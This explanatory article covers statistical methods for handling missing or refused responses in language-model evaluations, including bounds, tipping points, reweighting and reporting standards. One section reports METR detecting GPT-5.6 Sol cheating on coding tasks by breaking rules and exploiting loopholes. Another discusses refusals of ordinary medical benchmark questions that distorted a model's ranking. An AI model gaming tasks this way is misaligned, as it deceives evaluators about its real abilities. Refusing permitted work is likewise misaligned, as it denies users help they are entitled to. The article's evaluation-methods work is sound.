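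The last two rows of the table give the lowest possible rate, which counts none of the missing responses as showing the behaviour, and the highest, which counts all of them. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting every analysis of missing data with these bounds, because they need no assumption about why the data are missing. The distance between the bounds equals the share of responses missing, which is two percentage points for A and 15 for B. B's range contains all of A's, so either model could have the higher rate.

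To find the range for the difference between the models, the researcher has to make opposite assumptions about their missing responses. B's rate minus A's is lowest when none of B's missing responses and all of A's show the behaviour (6.0% − 10.0% = −4.0 points), and highest in the reverse case (21.0% − 8.0% = +13.0 points). Clinical trials do the same. The protocol for *IL-1 Signal Inhibition In Alcoholic Hepatitis (ISAIAH)*, a liver disease drug trial, defines its worst case as one in which every missing patient in the control group improved and every missing patient in the treatment group didn't. Applying one rule to both groups, such as "missing counts as a failure", doesn't give a worst case for the comparison. In the example, it puts B 11 points above A, which is inside this range and not at either end.

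Critics often object that bounds are too wide. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he considered the resulting error estimates too large to be useful. Manski replies that the width shows how little the data establish without further assumptions. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Here, bounds are enough for A, since few decisions depend on whether its rate is 8% or 10%, but for B they mainly show that the result depends on the 150 missing responses.

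A second source of data can narrow the bounds. Suppose the researcher also runs B on another platform with a different filter, where 110 responses are missing and 30 show the behaviour, giving bounds of 3.0% and 14.0%. If both platforms serve the same model, its full rate must lie within both ranges, so it is between 6.0% and 14.0%. Manski calls this an intersection bound. It assumes that the platforms run the same version of the model with the same settings. If the two ranges don't overlap and chance can't explain the gap, that assumption is wrong.

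Bounds also work for scores on a scale. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width of the bounds on a mean rating from 1 to M as (M − 1) times the share missing. With 15% of B's responses missing, the bounds on the mean are 0.6 points apart on a five-point scale and 15 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100.

The bounds assume the grader's verdicts are correct, so they leave out any error in the 60 cases it found or the 790 it cleared. That error can be large. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies language models that sort items into two classes when the true labels are unknown. It shows that without assumptions about the models' errors, the true share of items in a class could be anything from 0% to 100%, even if several models label every item. To narrow this range, the researcher needs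 outside information, such as responses labelled by people.

### The tipping-point test

Bounds include implausible cases, such as all 150 of B's missing responses showing a behaviour that appears in only 7% of its answers. A tipping-point test instead calculates how different the missing responses would have to be from the observed ones to change the conclusion, and the researcher then judges whether a difference that large is plausible.

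Write a for the share of A's missing responses that would show the behaviour and b for the share of B's. The models tie when

80 + 20a = 60 + 150b

If A's missing responses resemble its answered ones, a is 8.2%, and the models tie at b = 14.4%, about twice the rate among B's answered responses. The tie point depends little on the assumption about A. It is 13.3% if a = 0 and 26.7% if a = 100%. So A has the higher rate if b is below 13.3%, and B does if b is above 26.7%, whatever A's missing responses contain.

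Whether 14.4% is plausible depends on why B's 150 responses are missing. If B hit its rate limit, the missing responses should be like the others, and 14.4% is unlikely. If a filter blocked them based on their content, the true figure could easily be above 50%.

A researcher can sometimes measure b directly by asking again. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a second prompt to make the model answer every factual question that it declined the first time. As a check, the study compared the two prompts on questions that the model answered under both, and the right and wrong verdicts agreed more than 90% of the time. That check doesn't cover the refused questions, which have no first answer to compare. The method also works better when a model declines because it is unsure than when it declines because a request looks dangerous, since it may refuse such a request again.

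#### Two tipping points

A difference between models can lose its statistical significance before it changes direction, so there are two tipping points to find. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows this with simulated data on patients' own ratings of their health. The confidence interval for a treatment's benefit begins to include zero if the missing treated patients were 4.7 points worse than predicted, and the estimated benefit disappears at 7.2 points. Patients who responded and those who didn't differed on recorded characteristics by the equivalent of four to six points, so the paper describes 7.2 as possibly on the edge of what is plausible.

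In the two-model example, A's rate is 8.2% if its missing responses resemble the others. Even if none of B's missing responses showed the behaviour, B's rate would be 6.0%, and the 2.2-point difference would be just within the margin of error of about 2.3 points. We therefore can't conclude from this study that A is worse, whatever B's missing responses contain. We could conclude that B is worse only if at least about 32% of B's missing responses would show the behaviour.

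#### A test of Claude Fable 5

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5 with three other models on eight benchmarks. On the benchmarks where Fable 5 refused a meaningful share of questions, it ranks last if refusals count as wrong and first if they are excluded. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, while the other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on all the questions.

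A tipping-point test can show how much it matters that these scores cover different questions. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, counting refusals. If the study used the standard MedQA test of 1,273 questions, Fable 5 got 1,015 right and refused about 222. To match the best of the other models, it would have needed to get about 207 of those 222 right, or 93%. That seems achievable, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 missed questions, so most were probably easy. But even a perfect score on the refused questions would put Fable 5 only about 1.2 points ahead. The refusals clearly explain why it came last, but they are weaker evidence that it would otherwise have come first.

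### Reweighting by prompt type

Reweighting uses what the study recorded about the prompts. Suppose a third model, C, gets 200 sensitive prompts and 800 ordinary ones:

| | Sensitive | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 100 | 760 | 860 |
| Showing the behaviour | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Rate among answered | 30% | 5% | 7.9% |

Sensitive prompts make up 20% of the plan but only 11.6% of the answers, so the rate calculated from answered prompts alone is too low. Weighting each type's rate by its planned share gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Weighting each answer by the number of prompts planned for its type, divided by the number answered, gives the same result. Each sensitive answer then counts as 2 and each ordinary answer as about 1.05, so the weighted count is 60 + 40 = 100 in 1,000. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each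 answer's weight is one divided by the chance that a prompt of its type was answered. When that chance is based on more features than prompt type, researchers usually estimate it with a regression model.

Reweighting assumes that responses are "missing at random", meaning that within each type, the missing responses are like the observed ones. If a filter blocked the sensitive responses because they were harmful, the 100 missing ones might show the behaviour 60% of the time instead of 30%, and C's full rate would be 13%. The reweighted rate of 10% would still be closer to 13% than the unweighted 7.9%, but its confidence interval of about 7.8% to 12.2% would exclude the true rate.

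Weighting can't work if a type of case has no answers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) gave models patients' medical images. Claude models accepted at most 100 images, and the median case had 92. They returned answers for 65–66% of cases, compared with 99–100% for Gemini models. The study analysed each model on the cases it answered, and no weighting of those cases could recover Claude's accuracy on cases above the image limit. Comparing the models only on cases within the limit would be fair, but the result would apply only to patients with 100 images or fewer.

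A type with very few answers causes a similar problem. If the filter had let through only five of C's 200 sensitive prompts, each answer would count as 40, and a different result on one of them would change C's overall rate by four points.

*MIRROR* provides a useful comparison of methods, because parts of one of its experiments lost 28% of their API calls. The experiment measured how much a change of conditions reduced a failure rate in subjects where the models were weak. *MIRROR* reports the reduction under four treatments of the missing data:

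| Treatment | Reduction in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Answered responses only | 72.9% |
| Missing responses count as incorrect | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 72.9% |
| Bounds for moderate departures from "missing at random" | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The match between the answered-only and weighted figures shows only that the features used for weighting had little effect. Both figures rely on the assumption that no unrecorded difference separates the missing responses from the answered ones. The bounds support the claim that the change reduced failures, but not that it cut them by almost three quarters.

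### Multiple imputation

Imputation means filling in each missing value with a prediction. Filling in each value only once makes the data look more certain than they are, because later calculations treat the prediction as a real observation. Multiple imputation fills in the missing values several times, with different random draws, and uses the variation between the resulting estimates to measure the extra uncertainty.

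1. Fit a model that predicts whether a response shows the behaviour from what the study knows about it, such as the prompt's type, the same model's other repetitions and other models' results on the same prompt.
2. For each missing response, draw "yes" or "no" at random with the predicted probability. Do this several times, varying the fitted model slightly each time, since its estimates are uncertain too.
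3. Calculate the rate in each completed dataset and average the results.
4. Combine the two kinds of uncertainty using what statisticians call Rubin's rules. The total variance is W + (1 + 1/M) × V, where W is the average variance within each dataset, V is the variance of the rate between datasets, and M is the number of datasets.

Suppose five imputations for model B assign the behaviour to 7, 14, 10, 15 and 8 of its 150 missing responses. The five completed rates are 6.7%, 7.4%, 7.0%, 7.5% and 6.8%, averaging 7.1%. Treating the filled-in values as real gives a standard error of 0.81 points. Using Rubin's rules raises it to 0.90 and widens the 95% interval from about ±1.6 points to ±1.8.

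The average matches B's answered-only rate because these imputations use only B's own answers. Imputation changes the estimate only when it brings in other information. For example, if two other models showed the behaviour on most of the prompts where B's responses are missing, the filled-in values would rise. Being able to use such information is the main advantage over simple reweighting, which becomes impractical with dozens of prompt types.

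*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses results across models in this way. It tested 18 models on 61,498 prompts, and 47,521 of the 1.1 million scores (4.29%) were missing, partly because some model versions were no longer available. A neural network trained on the observed scores predicted most of the missing ones. This is single imputation, so later calculations don't account for the uncertainty in the predicted scores. A 4% gap probably matters little for the study's purpose, which is to choose a smaller set of prompts that gives similar results. The same approach would be riskier for refusals, because the network learns only from answered prompts and could give a refused request the score of ordinary prompts that resemble it.

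Imputation normally assumes that responses are missing at random, but researchers can change that assumption. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes adding penalties to the imputed values in drug trials until the main conclusion changes. This version of the tipping-point test also includes the imputation's uncertainty. For model B, the researcher could raise the predicted probabilities from 7% to 15%, 25% and 35% and see when the comparison with A changes.

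Researchers can also combine weighting and imputation. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reweights the sample to make up for people who skipped at least half of a block of questions, and makes five imputations for people who missed isolated ones. The same approach would suit a study that repeats each prompt, with weighting for prompts that lost most of their responses and imputation for those that lost one or two.

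The survey study also shows how to test a method before relying on it. It deleted some of the answers from 189 respondents under four different rules and compared how well each method recovered them. Someone evaluating a language model could take a set of prompts with complete responses, delete 57% of the harmful answers and 4.5% of the harmless ones, and compare each method's rate with the known one. This test shows how a method behaves under the chosen deletion rule, but not which rule the real losses followed.

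### Lee's bounds for two conditions

Many experiments compare one model under two conditions, such as two system prompts, and the conditions often lose different numbers of responses. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to respond in a condition that gave it no information and in most of the conditions about fracking. Claude 3 Haiku's failures were mostly in conditions about a different topic. The remaining answers in the two conditions may then come from different kinds of prompt, even if the researcher assigned the prompts at random.

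Lee (2009) developed bounds for this problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training affected who had a job. Lee's method compares only the people who would have had a job with or without the training. It calculates how many extra observed outcomes one group has, then removes that number from the top or the bottom of that group's results.

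Suppose now that A and B are the same model under two system prompts, and that the researcher randomly assigned 1,000 prompts to each. A has 980 answers and B has 850, so 130 of A's answers, or 13.3%, come from prompts that would have had no answer under B. Nobody knows which 130. If none of them show the behaviour, A's rate on the remaining answers is 80 in 850, or 9.4%. If they include all 80 of A's answers that show it, the rate is 0 in 850. B's rate is 7.1%, so A's rate minus B's is between −7.1 and +2.4 percentage points for prompts that get an answer under both system prompts. The worst-case range, which covers all prompts, is −13.0 to +4.0 points.

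The width of Lee's bounds depends on the difference between the two loss rates, not on their size. In the Job Corps data, about 54% of wages were missing 90 weeks after the start, but Lee's bounds on the programme's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%. Near the end of the fourth year, worst-case bounds on the same data were about −75% and +80%.

Lee's method relies on two assumptions. The researcher must have assigned prompts to conditions at random, and the change of condition must affect losses in only one direction, so every prompt that gets an answer under B must also get one under A. The second assumption fails if A's system prompt makes the model refuse medical questions while B's makes it refuse legal ones. If each condition lost 10% of its responses in this way, the method would remove nothing and give a single exact difference, although the two sets of answers cover different subjects.

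Researchers can't fully check the one-direction assumption in a trial with people, because each person receives only one treatment. With a language model, they can send the same prompts under both conditions and count those that only B answers. But if every prompt runs under both conditions, they can directly compare the responses to prompts that both answered, without trimming. Lee's bounds are therefore most useful when each prompt ran under only one condition, for example in a finished study that someone else designed.

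Lee also describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that drops the one-direction assumption and trims both groups. It works only if the two groups' shares of answered prompts add up to more than 100%. In the example they add up to 183%, and the range becomes −7.2 to +4.8 points.

### Adding sampling error

Bounds show the uncertainty caused by the missing responses, but the 1,000 prompts are themselves a sample, and a different sample would have given slightly different bounds. Extending each bound outward by a multiple of its standard error accounts for this. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that when the bounds are far apart, 1.645 standard errors are enough for a 95% interval that aims to cover the true rate, instead of the usual 1.96. The true rate can't be close to both bounds at once, so sampling error can leave it outside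 the interval on only one side.

When the bounds are close together, the right multiplier is between 1.645 and 1.96. It is the value of C that solves

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Δ is the distance between the bounds, s is the larger of their two standard errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With three missing responses in 1,000 and a rate of about 8%, C is about 1.82. For the two models, C is almost exactly 1.645:

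| | Bounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0% to 10.0% | 6.6% to 11.6% |
| Model B | 6.0% to 21.0% | 4.8% to 23.1% |

Almost all the uncertainty for B comes from the missing responses, while most of the uncertainty for A comes from the sample size. More prompts would help with A, but reducing the uncertainty for B would require losing fewer responses or having better evidence about the missing ones. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that Imbens and Manski's general result relies on a hidden assumption about how precisely the researcher can estimate the distance between the bounds. Imbens and Manski had shown that a mean with missing data meets their conditions, so their formula is safe to use here.

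These calculations treat the 1,000 samples as independent. If they come from 200 prompts run five times each, responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and the real interval is wider. Kashif and colleagues handle this by resampling prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to a drawn prompt together. They recalculate the result for each resample and repeat this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for bounds if the researcher recalculates both each time.

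The interval also depends on whether the result is about the prompts tested or about others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of similar questions. The full report recommends a type of regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and often gives narrower intervals. This model can be fitted when responses are missing, but it then assumes that they are missing at random.

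### When losses are too small to matter

Missing responses can't change a rate by more than their share of the planned samples, so the first check is whether a change of that size would affect the conclusion. If A had scored 25% instead of 8.2%, B's highest possible rate of 21.0% would still be lower, so no further analysis would be needed. Missing responses also matter little if their possible effect is far smaller than the sampling error. Two missing responses in 1,000 can raise an 8% rate by at most 0.2 points, while the margin of error is about 1.7 points.

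*RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biology questions, lost six of its 13,395 trials (0.04%) to timeouts. Researchers should also calculate the share of trials lost for each model. The study gave each of its 19 models 705 trials, and the six timeouts occurred in three models, so no model lost more than four trials. The missing trials could change a model's refusal rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, which would matter only if two models were almost tied.

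Rare behaviours need a stricter standard for missing responses. Suppose 997 of 1,000 responses arrive and none shows the behaviour. Based on those 997 alone, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 0.3%. If all three missing responses would have shown the behaviour, the limit is about 0.8%. A researcher who wants to claim a rate below 0.5% therefore can't ignore the missing responses. With so few, the easiest solution is to read the logs and find out what happened to each one.

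### Keeping only the prompts that every model answered

Researchers often compare models on only the prompts that all of them answered, which is the principal stratum strategy for refusals. This removes the prompts most likely to draw refusals, and each added model can remove more. Suppose several models, like C, each answer half of the sensitive prompts and 95% of the ordinary ones, independently of one another:

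| Models in the comparison | Sensitive prompts left | Ordinary prompts left | Sensitive share | C's rate on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all planned prompts) | 200 | 800 | 20% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 760 | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 50 | 722 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 25 | 686 | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 619 | 1.0% | 5.2% |

C's measured rate falls by almost half, although C hasn't changed. With five models, the study in effect tests only ordinary prompts, so a model that behaves badly only on sensitive prompts would look fine. If all the models refuse the same prompts, the shift stops at the second row. Real models probably fall between the two cases.

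If even one model often declines to answer, keeping only the prompts that every model answered can greatly change the mix of prompts. In the first set of prompts in Kashif and colleagues, Llama answered only 40 of 60 about Americans and 17 of 60 about North Koreans, while Gemma and Mistral answered all of them. Keeping only the prompts that all three answered would raise the share about Americans from 50% to 70% and discard most of the evidence on how Gemma and Mistral treat North Koreans.

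Excluding every unit that had a problem can cause the same bias. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve the code that runs them on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Failed or incomplete attempts affected eight lineages, each a series of successive versions of the code. Excluding the seven lineages in which a failure affected an endpoint reduced the gain on unseen games to 1.02 points, but all seven had improved, so the exclusion removed only successes. The study's main gap stays positive under every exclusion tested, but under worst-case bounds its sign depends on how the analysis treats the recovered attempts.

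*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports both a common-prompt analysis, which includes only questions with valid answers from both systems, and a whole-test analysis, which includes all 1,273 questions and counts a failed first call as wrong even if a retry succeeded. The study also excludes 108 questions that seemed to depend on a missing image. It excludes the same questions for every system, so this can't favour a system for failing to answer, but the researchers label the analysis post hoc because they flagged the questions only after reviewing the outcomes. When the common-prompt and whole-test analyses disagree, the researcher can count how many prompts of each type the common set has lost, then reweight the remaining ones to the planned mix, provided that every type still has enough answers.

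## Reporting failures and exclusions

Readers need counts to calculate bounds, find tipping points or reweight results. If a paper reports only that 6% of a model's responses were harmful, they can't do any of these calculations or tell whether a filter removed the worst answers. The information they need fits into two small tables and three sentences, as long as the researcher settled the rules before the run.

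### Fixing the rules first

Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 850 scored responses, 51 of them harmful. Of the other 150 prompts, filters blocked 60, length limits cut off the responses to 40, 30 timed out, and the grader failed on 20. The researcher could exclude each of these four categories, count it as harmless or count it as harmful, which gives 81 combinations and harm rates from 5.1% to 20.1%. Never counting a missing response as harmful still leaves 16 combinations, so the researcher needs to choose the rule before seeing any results.

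In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, released *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models. Its glossary describes preregistration as good practice and uses the term to include drafting and approving both the experiments and "draft reports of results" before testing starts. For missing responses, the draft report is an outcome table with empty cells. Writing the row labels requires researchers to decide, for example, where a truncated refusal belongs.

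When a rule turns out not to work, the researcher should report what changed, when and why, and also give the result under the old rule. The same applies to bug fixes. The International Network advises evaluators who find a bug to consider rerunning the affected part and to record any fix. Readers also need to know how many samples the researcher reran and what the first results were, because a rerun after a disappointing result is a selective retry.

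Studies should also report changes to their prompts. The guide allows evaluators to reword prompts over several runs to reduce refusals, if they document each version and test the changes on items that aren't in the final results. A study that does this should also state the refusal rate under the original wording, which is closer to what someone who hasn't tuned their prompts will see.

### The reporting table

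In the example, the researcher randomly assigned 500 prompts to a baseline condition and 500 to a condition in which the model receives a system prompt to play a fictional character.

| | Baseline | Role-play | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned samples | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 514 | 527 | 1,041 |
| Filter block | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Truncation | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Timeout | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Grader failure | 8 | 12 | 20 |
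| Scored | 455 | 395 | 850 |
| Model refusals among the scored responses | 70 | 85 | 155 |
| Harmful responses | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Coverage | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Harmful rate, scored responses only | 4.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Harmful rate, filter blocks counted as harmless | 4.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest possible rate | 4.0% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Highest possible rate | 13.0% | 27.2% | 20.1% |

The last four rows show the result under different treatments of the missing cases. Readers who want to know what users of the deployed system receive can use the row that counts filter blocks as harmless, though that row still excludes truncations, timeouts and grader failures.

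The settings go in a second table:

| Setting | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model | Same version requested and returned for every sample; provider's own API; run on 5 and 6 October 2026 |
| Safeguards | Provider's classifiers on |
| Output limit | 16,000 tokens, including reasoning |
| Time limit | 10 minutes per attempt |
| Retries | Up to five, only after rate limits and server errors; client library's retries off |
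| Fallback | Off |
| Grader | One model, one call per response; unreadable verdicts left unscored |
| Model refusals | Scored as harmless |
| Denominator | Scored responses for the main rate, planned samples for the bounds |

Settings can explain some of the counts. Reaching 16,000 tokens in ten minutes takes about 27 tokens per second, so on a slower service the 30 timeouts and the 40 truncations may have the same cause.

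Three sentences would be enough to accompany the tables:

> Of 1,000 planned samples, 850 received a score, and 51 of those (6.0%) were harmful. The rate over all planned samples is between 5.1% and 20.1%, depending on how many of the 150 missing responses were harmful. The rate was higher under role-play than at baseline (7.8% against 4.4%), and this difference would disappear only if at least 24% of the missing baseline responses were harmful. The researchers fixed the rules for limits, retries and exclusions before the run and did not change them.

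The 24% comes from a tipping-point test. Baseline has 11 fewer harmful responses than role-play and 45 missing responses, so at least 11 of those 45 would have to be harmful for baseline to match role-play, even if none of the missing role-play responses were harmful. An abstract with room for only one sentence should keep the first, because it gives the denominator and the range.

Researchers can also publish a file with one row per sample, containing the prompt's ID, the condition, the outcome category and the score. Readers can then calculate the rate under any rule they like and see whether losses fall on the same prompts, which the summary table doesn't show. For example, if a study runs 20 prompts five times each and loses 20 of the 100 samples, it could have lost all five samples for four prompts, leaving no data on those four, or one sample for every prompt, leaving four answers to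 each.

Such a file needn't contain dangerous text. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to withhold material that could help attackers, such as jailbreak methods and test questions about weapons, while giving enough information to assess the results. Researchers can normally publish outcome categories and scores, even from a study of weapons knowledge, because these usually reveal little about the prompts.

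### Conventions for trials and surveys

Medicine and survey research have long had reporting conventions. In medicine, the main one is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which many journals ask authors to follow. Its flow diagram follows patients through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. It shows how many people the researchers assessed for enrolment and how many they excluded, with reasons. For each treatment group, it then shows how many patients the researchers assigned, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out or stopped treatment and why, and how many the analysis included.

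The stages are easy to apply to language model experiments. Enrolment covers the prompts the researchers wrote or collected, minus any they removed before the run. Allocation covers the planned samples in each condition, follow-up covers the blocks, truncations and timeouts, and analysis covers the scored responses. Researchers can easily forget enrolment because the prompts they drop before the run never appear in the log.

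The diagram also shows when an exclusion happened. The 108 questions that the medical benchmark study left out would appear under analysis, not enrolment, so a reader would see that the researchers knew the results when they excluded them. The diagram doesn't specify which patients an analysis should include, but the accompanying checklist has an item for authors to state this. Its 2025 version also has an item on how they handled missing data.

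For surveys, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard codes for how each attempted interview ended and six numbered definitions of the response rate. They differ in whether a partial interview counts as a response and in what happens to cases that may not belong in the survey, such as a phone number that nobody ever answers. Suppose a survey calls 1,000 numbers and gets 400 complete interviews and 50 partial ones. Another 250 households refuse or are never available, and 300 numbers never answer. If the researchers estimate that half of those 300 are households, the six definitions give:

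| Definition | Partial interviews | Unanswered numbers in the denominator | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR1 | Don't count | All 300 | 40% |
| RR2 | Count | All 300 | 45% |
| RR3 | Don't count | The estimated 150 | 47% |
| RR4 | Count | The estimated 150 | 53% |
| RR5 | Don't count | None | 57% |
| RR6 | Count | None | 64% |

One survey can thus have a response rate of 40% or 64%. AAPOR asks researchers to name the definition they used, and to explain the estimate if they used RR3 or RR4. Language model research has no equivalent numbering, but researchers can put the denominator in the name of each rate, as in "harmful rate among scored responses".

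AAPOR also defines refusal, contact and cooperation rates, so researchers can report how many people they reached separately from how many of those agreed to answer. A filter that stops a prompt is like a failure to make contact, since the model never receives the question. If all 60 filter blocks in the example stopped the prompt, 940 prompts reached the model and 850 of them (90%) ended with a score, compared with coverage of 85% across all 1,000 prompts.

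Like coverage, none of the AAPOR rates shows how different the missing cases are from the others.

### Guidance for AI tests

NIST's draft *AI 800-2* is voluntary guidance for people who run automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's July guide still cites *AI 800-2* as an initial public draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October.

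According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton's researchers support this because their review of agents' transcripts found incorrect charges and refunds that accuracy scores alone would have hidden. These practices would help readers a good deal, but a study could follow all of them without stating how many responses it dropped.

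The International Network's guide, the Canadian post and UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* contain more direct advice on failures. The UK AISI document was written for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run in Inspect, and a separate checklist contains its most important points.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| International Network | Keep full logs of the model and the grader; record the provider, version and settings; sort failures into categories; state whether safeguards were on | Truncation, timeouts, retries and the denominator |
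| ISED | State the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest; give confidence intervals; say how far people checked automated scoring | Numbers of failed or excluded samples |
| UK AISI | Record why each sample ended; check that limits are high enough; let unexpected errors crash the program | Refusals, truncated responses and how to report exclusions |

In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to keep logs and categorise failures, but doesn't ask them to publish the counts, so later readers without access to the logs gain little. The guide's glossary defines refusals as cases in which models decline "due to safeguards", which doesn't separate a model refusal from a filter block. The guide also doesn't cover agents, tests of safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many of those studies measure rare behaviours, for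 which even small losses of data matter.

The Canadian post warns that a language model used to count refusals can make systematic mistakes, and recommends that people check a sample. Its example of a confidence interval is a model that scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval would be the same if the study had planned 120 questions and dropped 20 that got no answer, so it wouldn't show the exclusions. Before any sampling error, the score on all 120 questions would be 69% if the 20 were all counted as wrong and 86% if they were all counted as right.

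UK AISI advises setting limits by having a capable model attempt the task and seeing how many turns, tokens and seconds it uses. One model isn't enough for a comparison, because, as UK AISI notes on the same page, some models need more turns to return a plan and then carry it out separately. UK AISI also advises letting errors crash the program, which is sound for bugs because they would otherwise produce wrong scores unnoticed. It recommends that code distinguish "no data" from an empty value, which would keep a missing response separate from an empty string.

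None of the three calls for a count of the cases lost at each stage in each group, with reasons, which a CONSORT diagram requires. Adding it would take evaluators very little work, because anyone who follows the advice on logs already has the numbers.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Exclusion rules matter even when every response arrives. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It also reports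 that METR normally counts a run as failed if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

R&D World, a trade publication, reports the results under three treatments:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Readers who saw only that figure would think Sol was fairly ordinary for its time, while the highest estimate alone would make it seem far ahead of every other model.

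Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours is probably too low as a measure of ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it may not have done. Discarding the runs assumes that Sol would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on comparable tasks where it didn't. It also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, so the interval is very wide. The two higher estimates are well beyond the one-day length of the longest tasks, so they depend on extrapolation.

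METR didn't choose between the three results and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. Publishing all three was the right decision, because the spread shows how much the result depends on the rule. METR also named its standard rule, so readers can compare 11.3 hours with the results of earlier models scored in the same way. Analyzing the same runs in more ways can't make the estimate precise, which would take new runs with the loopholes closed. The International Network suggests disabling internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts for cheating.

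METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. The Canadian guidance asks evaluators to declare this kind of conflict of interest, and readers should weigh it, although the published results are not favorable to OpenAI.

### When coverage is too low to publish

A researcher who gets answers to a third of the prompts has to decide whether to publish a rate at all. Minimum levels of coverage are tempting because they are simple, but the right level depends on the claim. Suppose two models each lose a share m of their samples, and their rates among scored responses differ by d. The model with the lower rate stays lower, whatever the missing responses contain, if

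m < d / (1 + d)

With a difference of 15 points, the ranking holds for losses of up to 13%. With a difference of two points, it holds for losses of less than 2%. A claim that a rate is below some level t holds for any loss smaller than (t − p) / (1 − p), where p is the rate among scored responses. For example, a measured rate of 5% supports "below 10%" if less than 5.3% of the samples are missing. These limits don't include sampling error, so the real ones are somewhat stricter.

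Results can also be informative when coverage is low. If only 300 of 1,000 responses arrive and 200 of them are harmful, at least 20% of the model's responses to these prompts are harmful. A safety team that left out this result because coverage was 30% would be withholding important information.

The main argument for withholding a weak result is that its warnings get lost when the score is repeated. Leaderboards, slides and news articles usually leave out the sentence about coverage. Publishing partial scores also gives developers little reason to fix timeouts that remove the hardest tasks, so an incomplete run shouldn't be ranked beside complete ones. ARC Prize kept its high-effort o3 run off the leaderboard, but didn't state how much coverage a run needed to be included.

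There are good arguments for publishing results with poor coverage alongside a warning. The losses are themselves a finding, since other researchers who run the same model with the same settings will probably have them too, and a published report can save them from paying for the same failed run. Someone may also be able to fill the gap with results from, for example, another platform or a lower effort setting. And if researchers may withhold any result with poor coverage, they can do so selectively. A developer could publish at 80% coverage when its model looks safe, but cite the same coverage as a reason to withhold results when the model looks dangerous.

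The best compromise is for a study to always publish the outcome table and the bounds, but give a single rate only if its main claim holds across the bounds or it has outside evidence about the missing responses. Otherwise, the abstract should give the range, so that readers can't quote a single figure without its warning.

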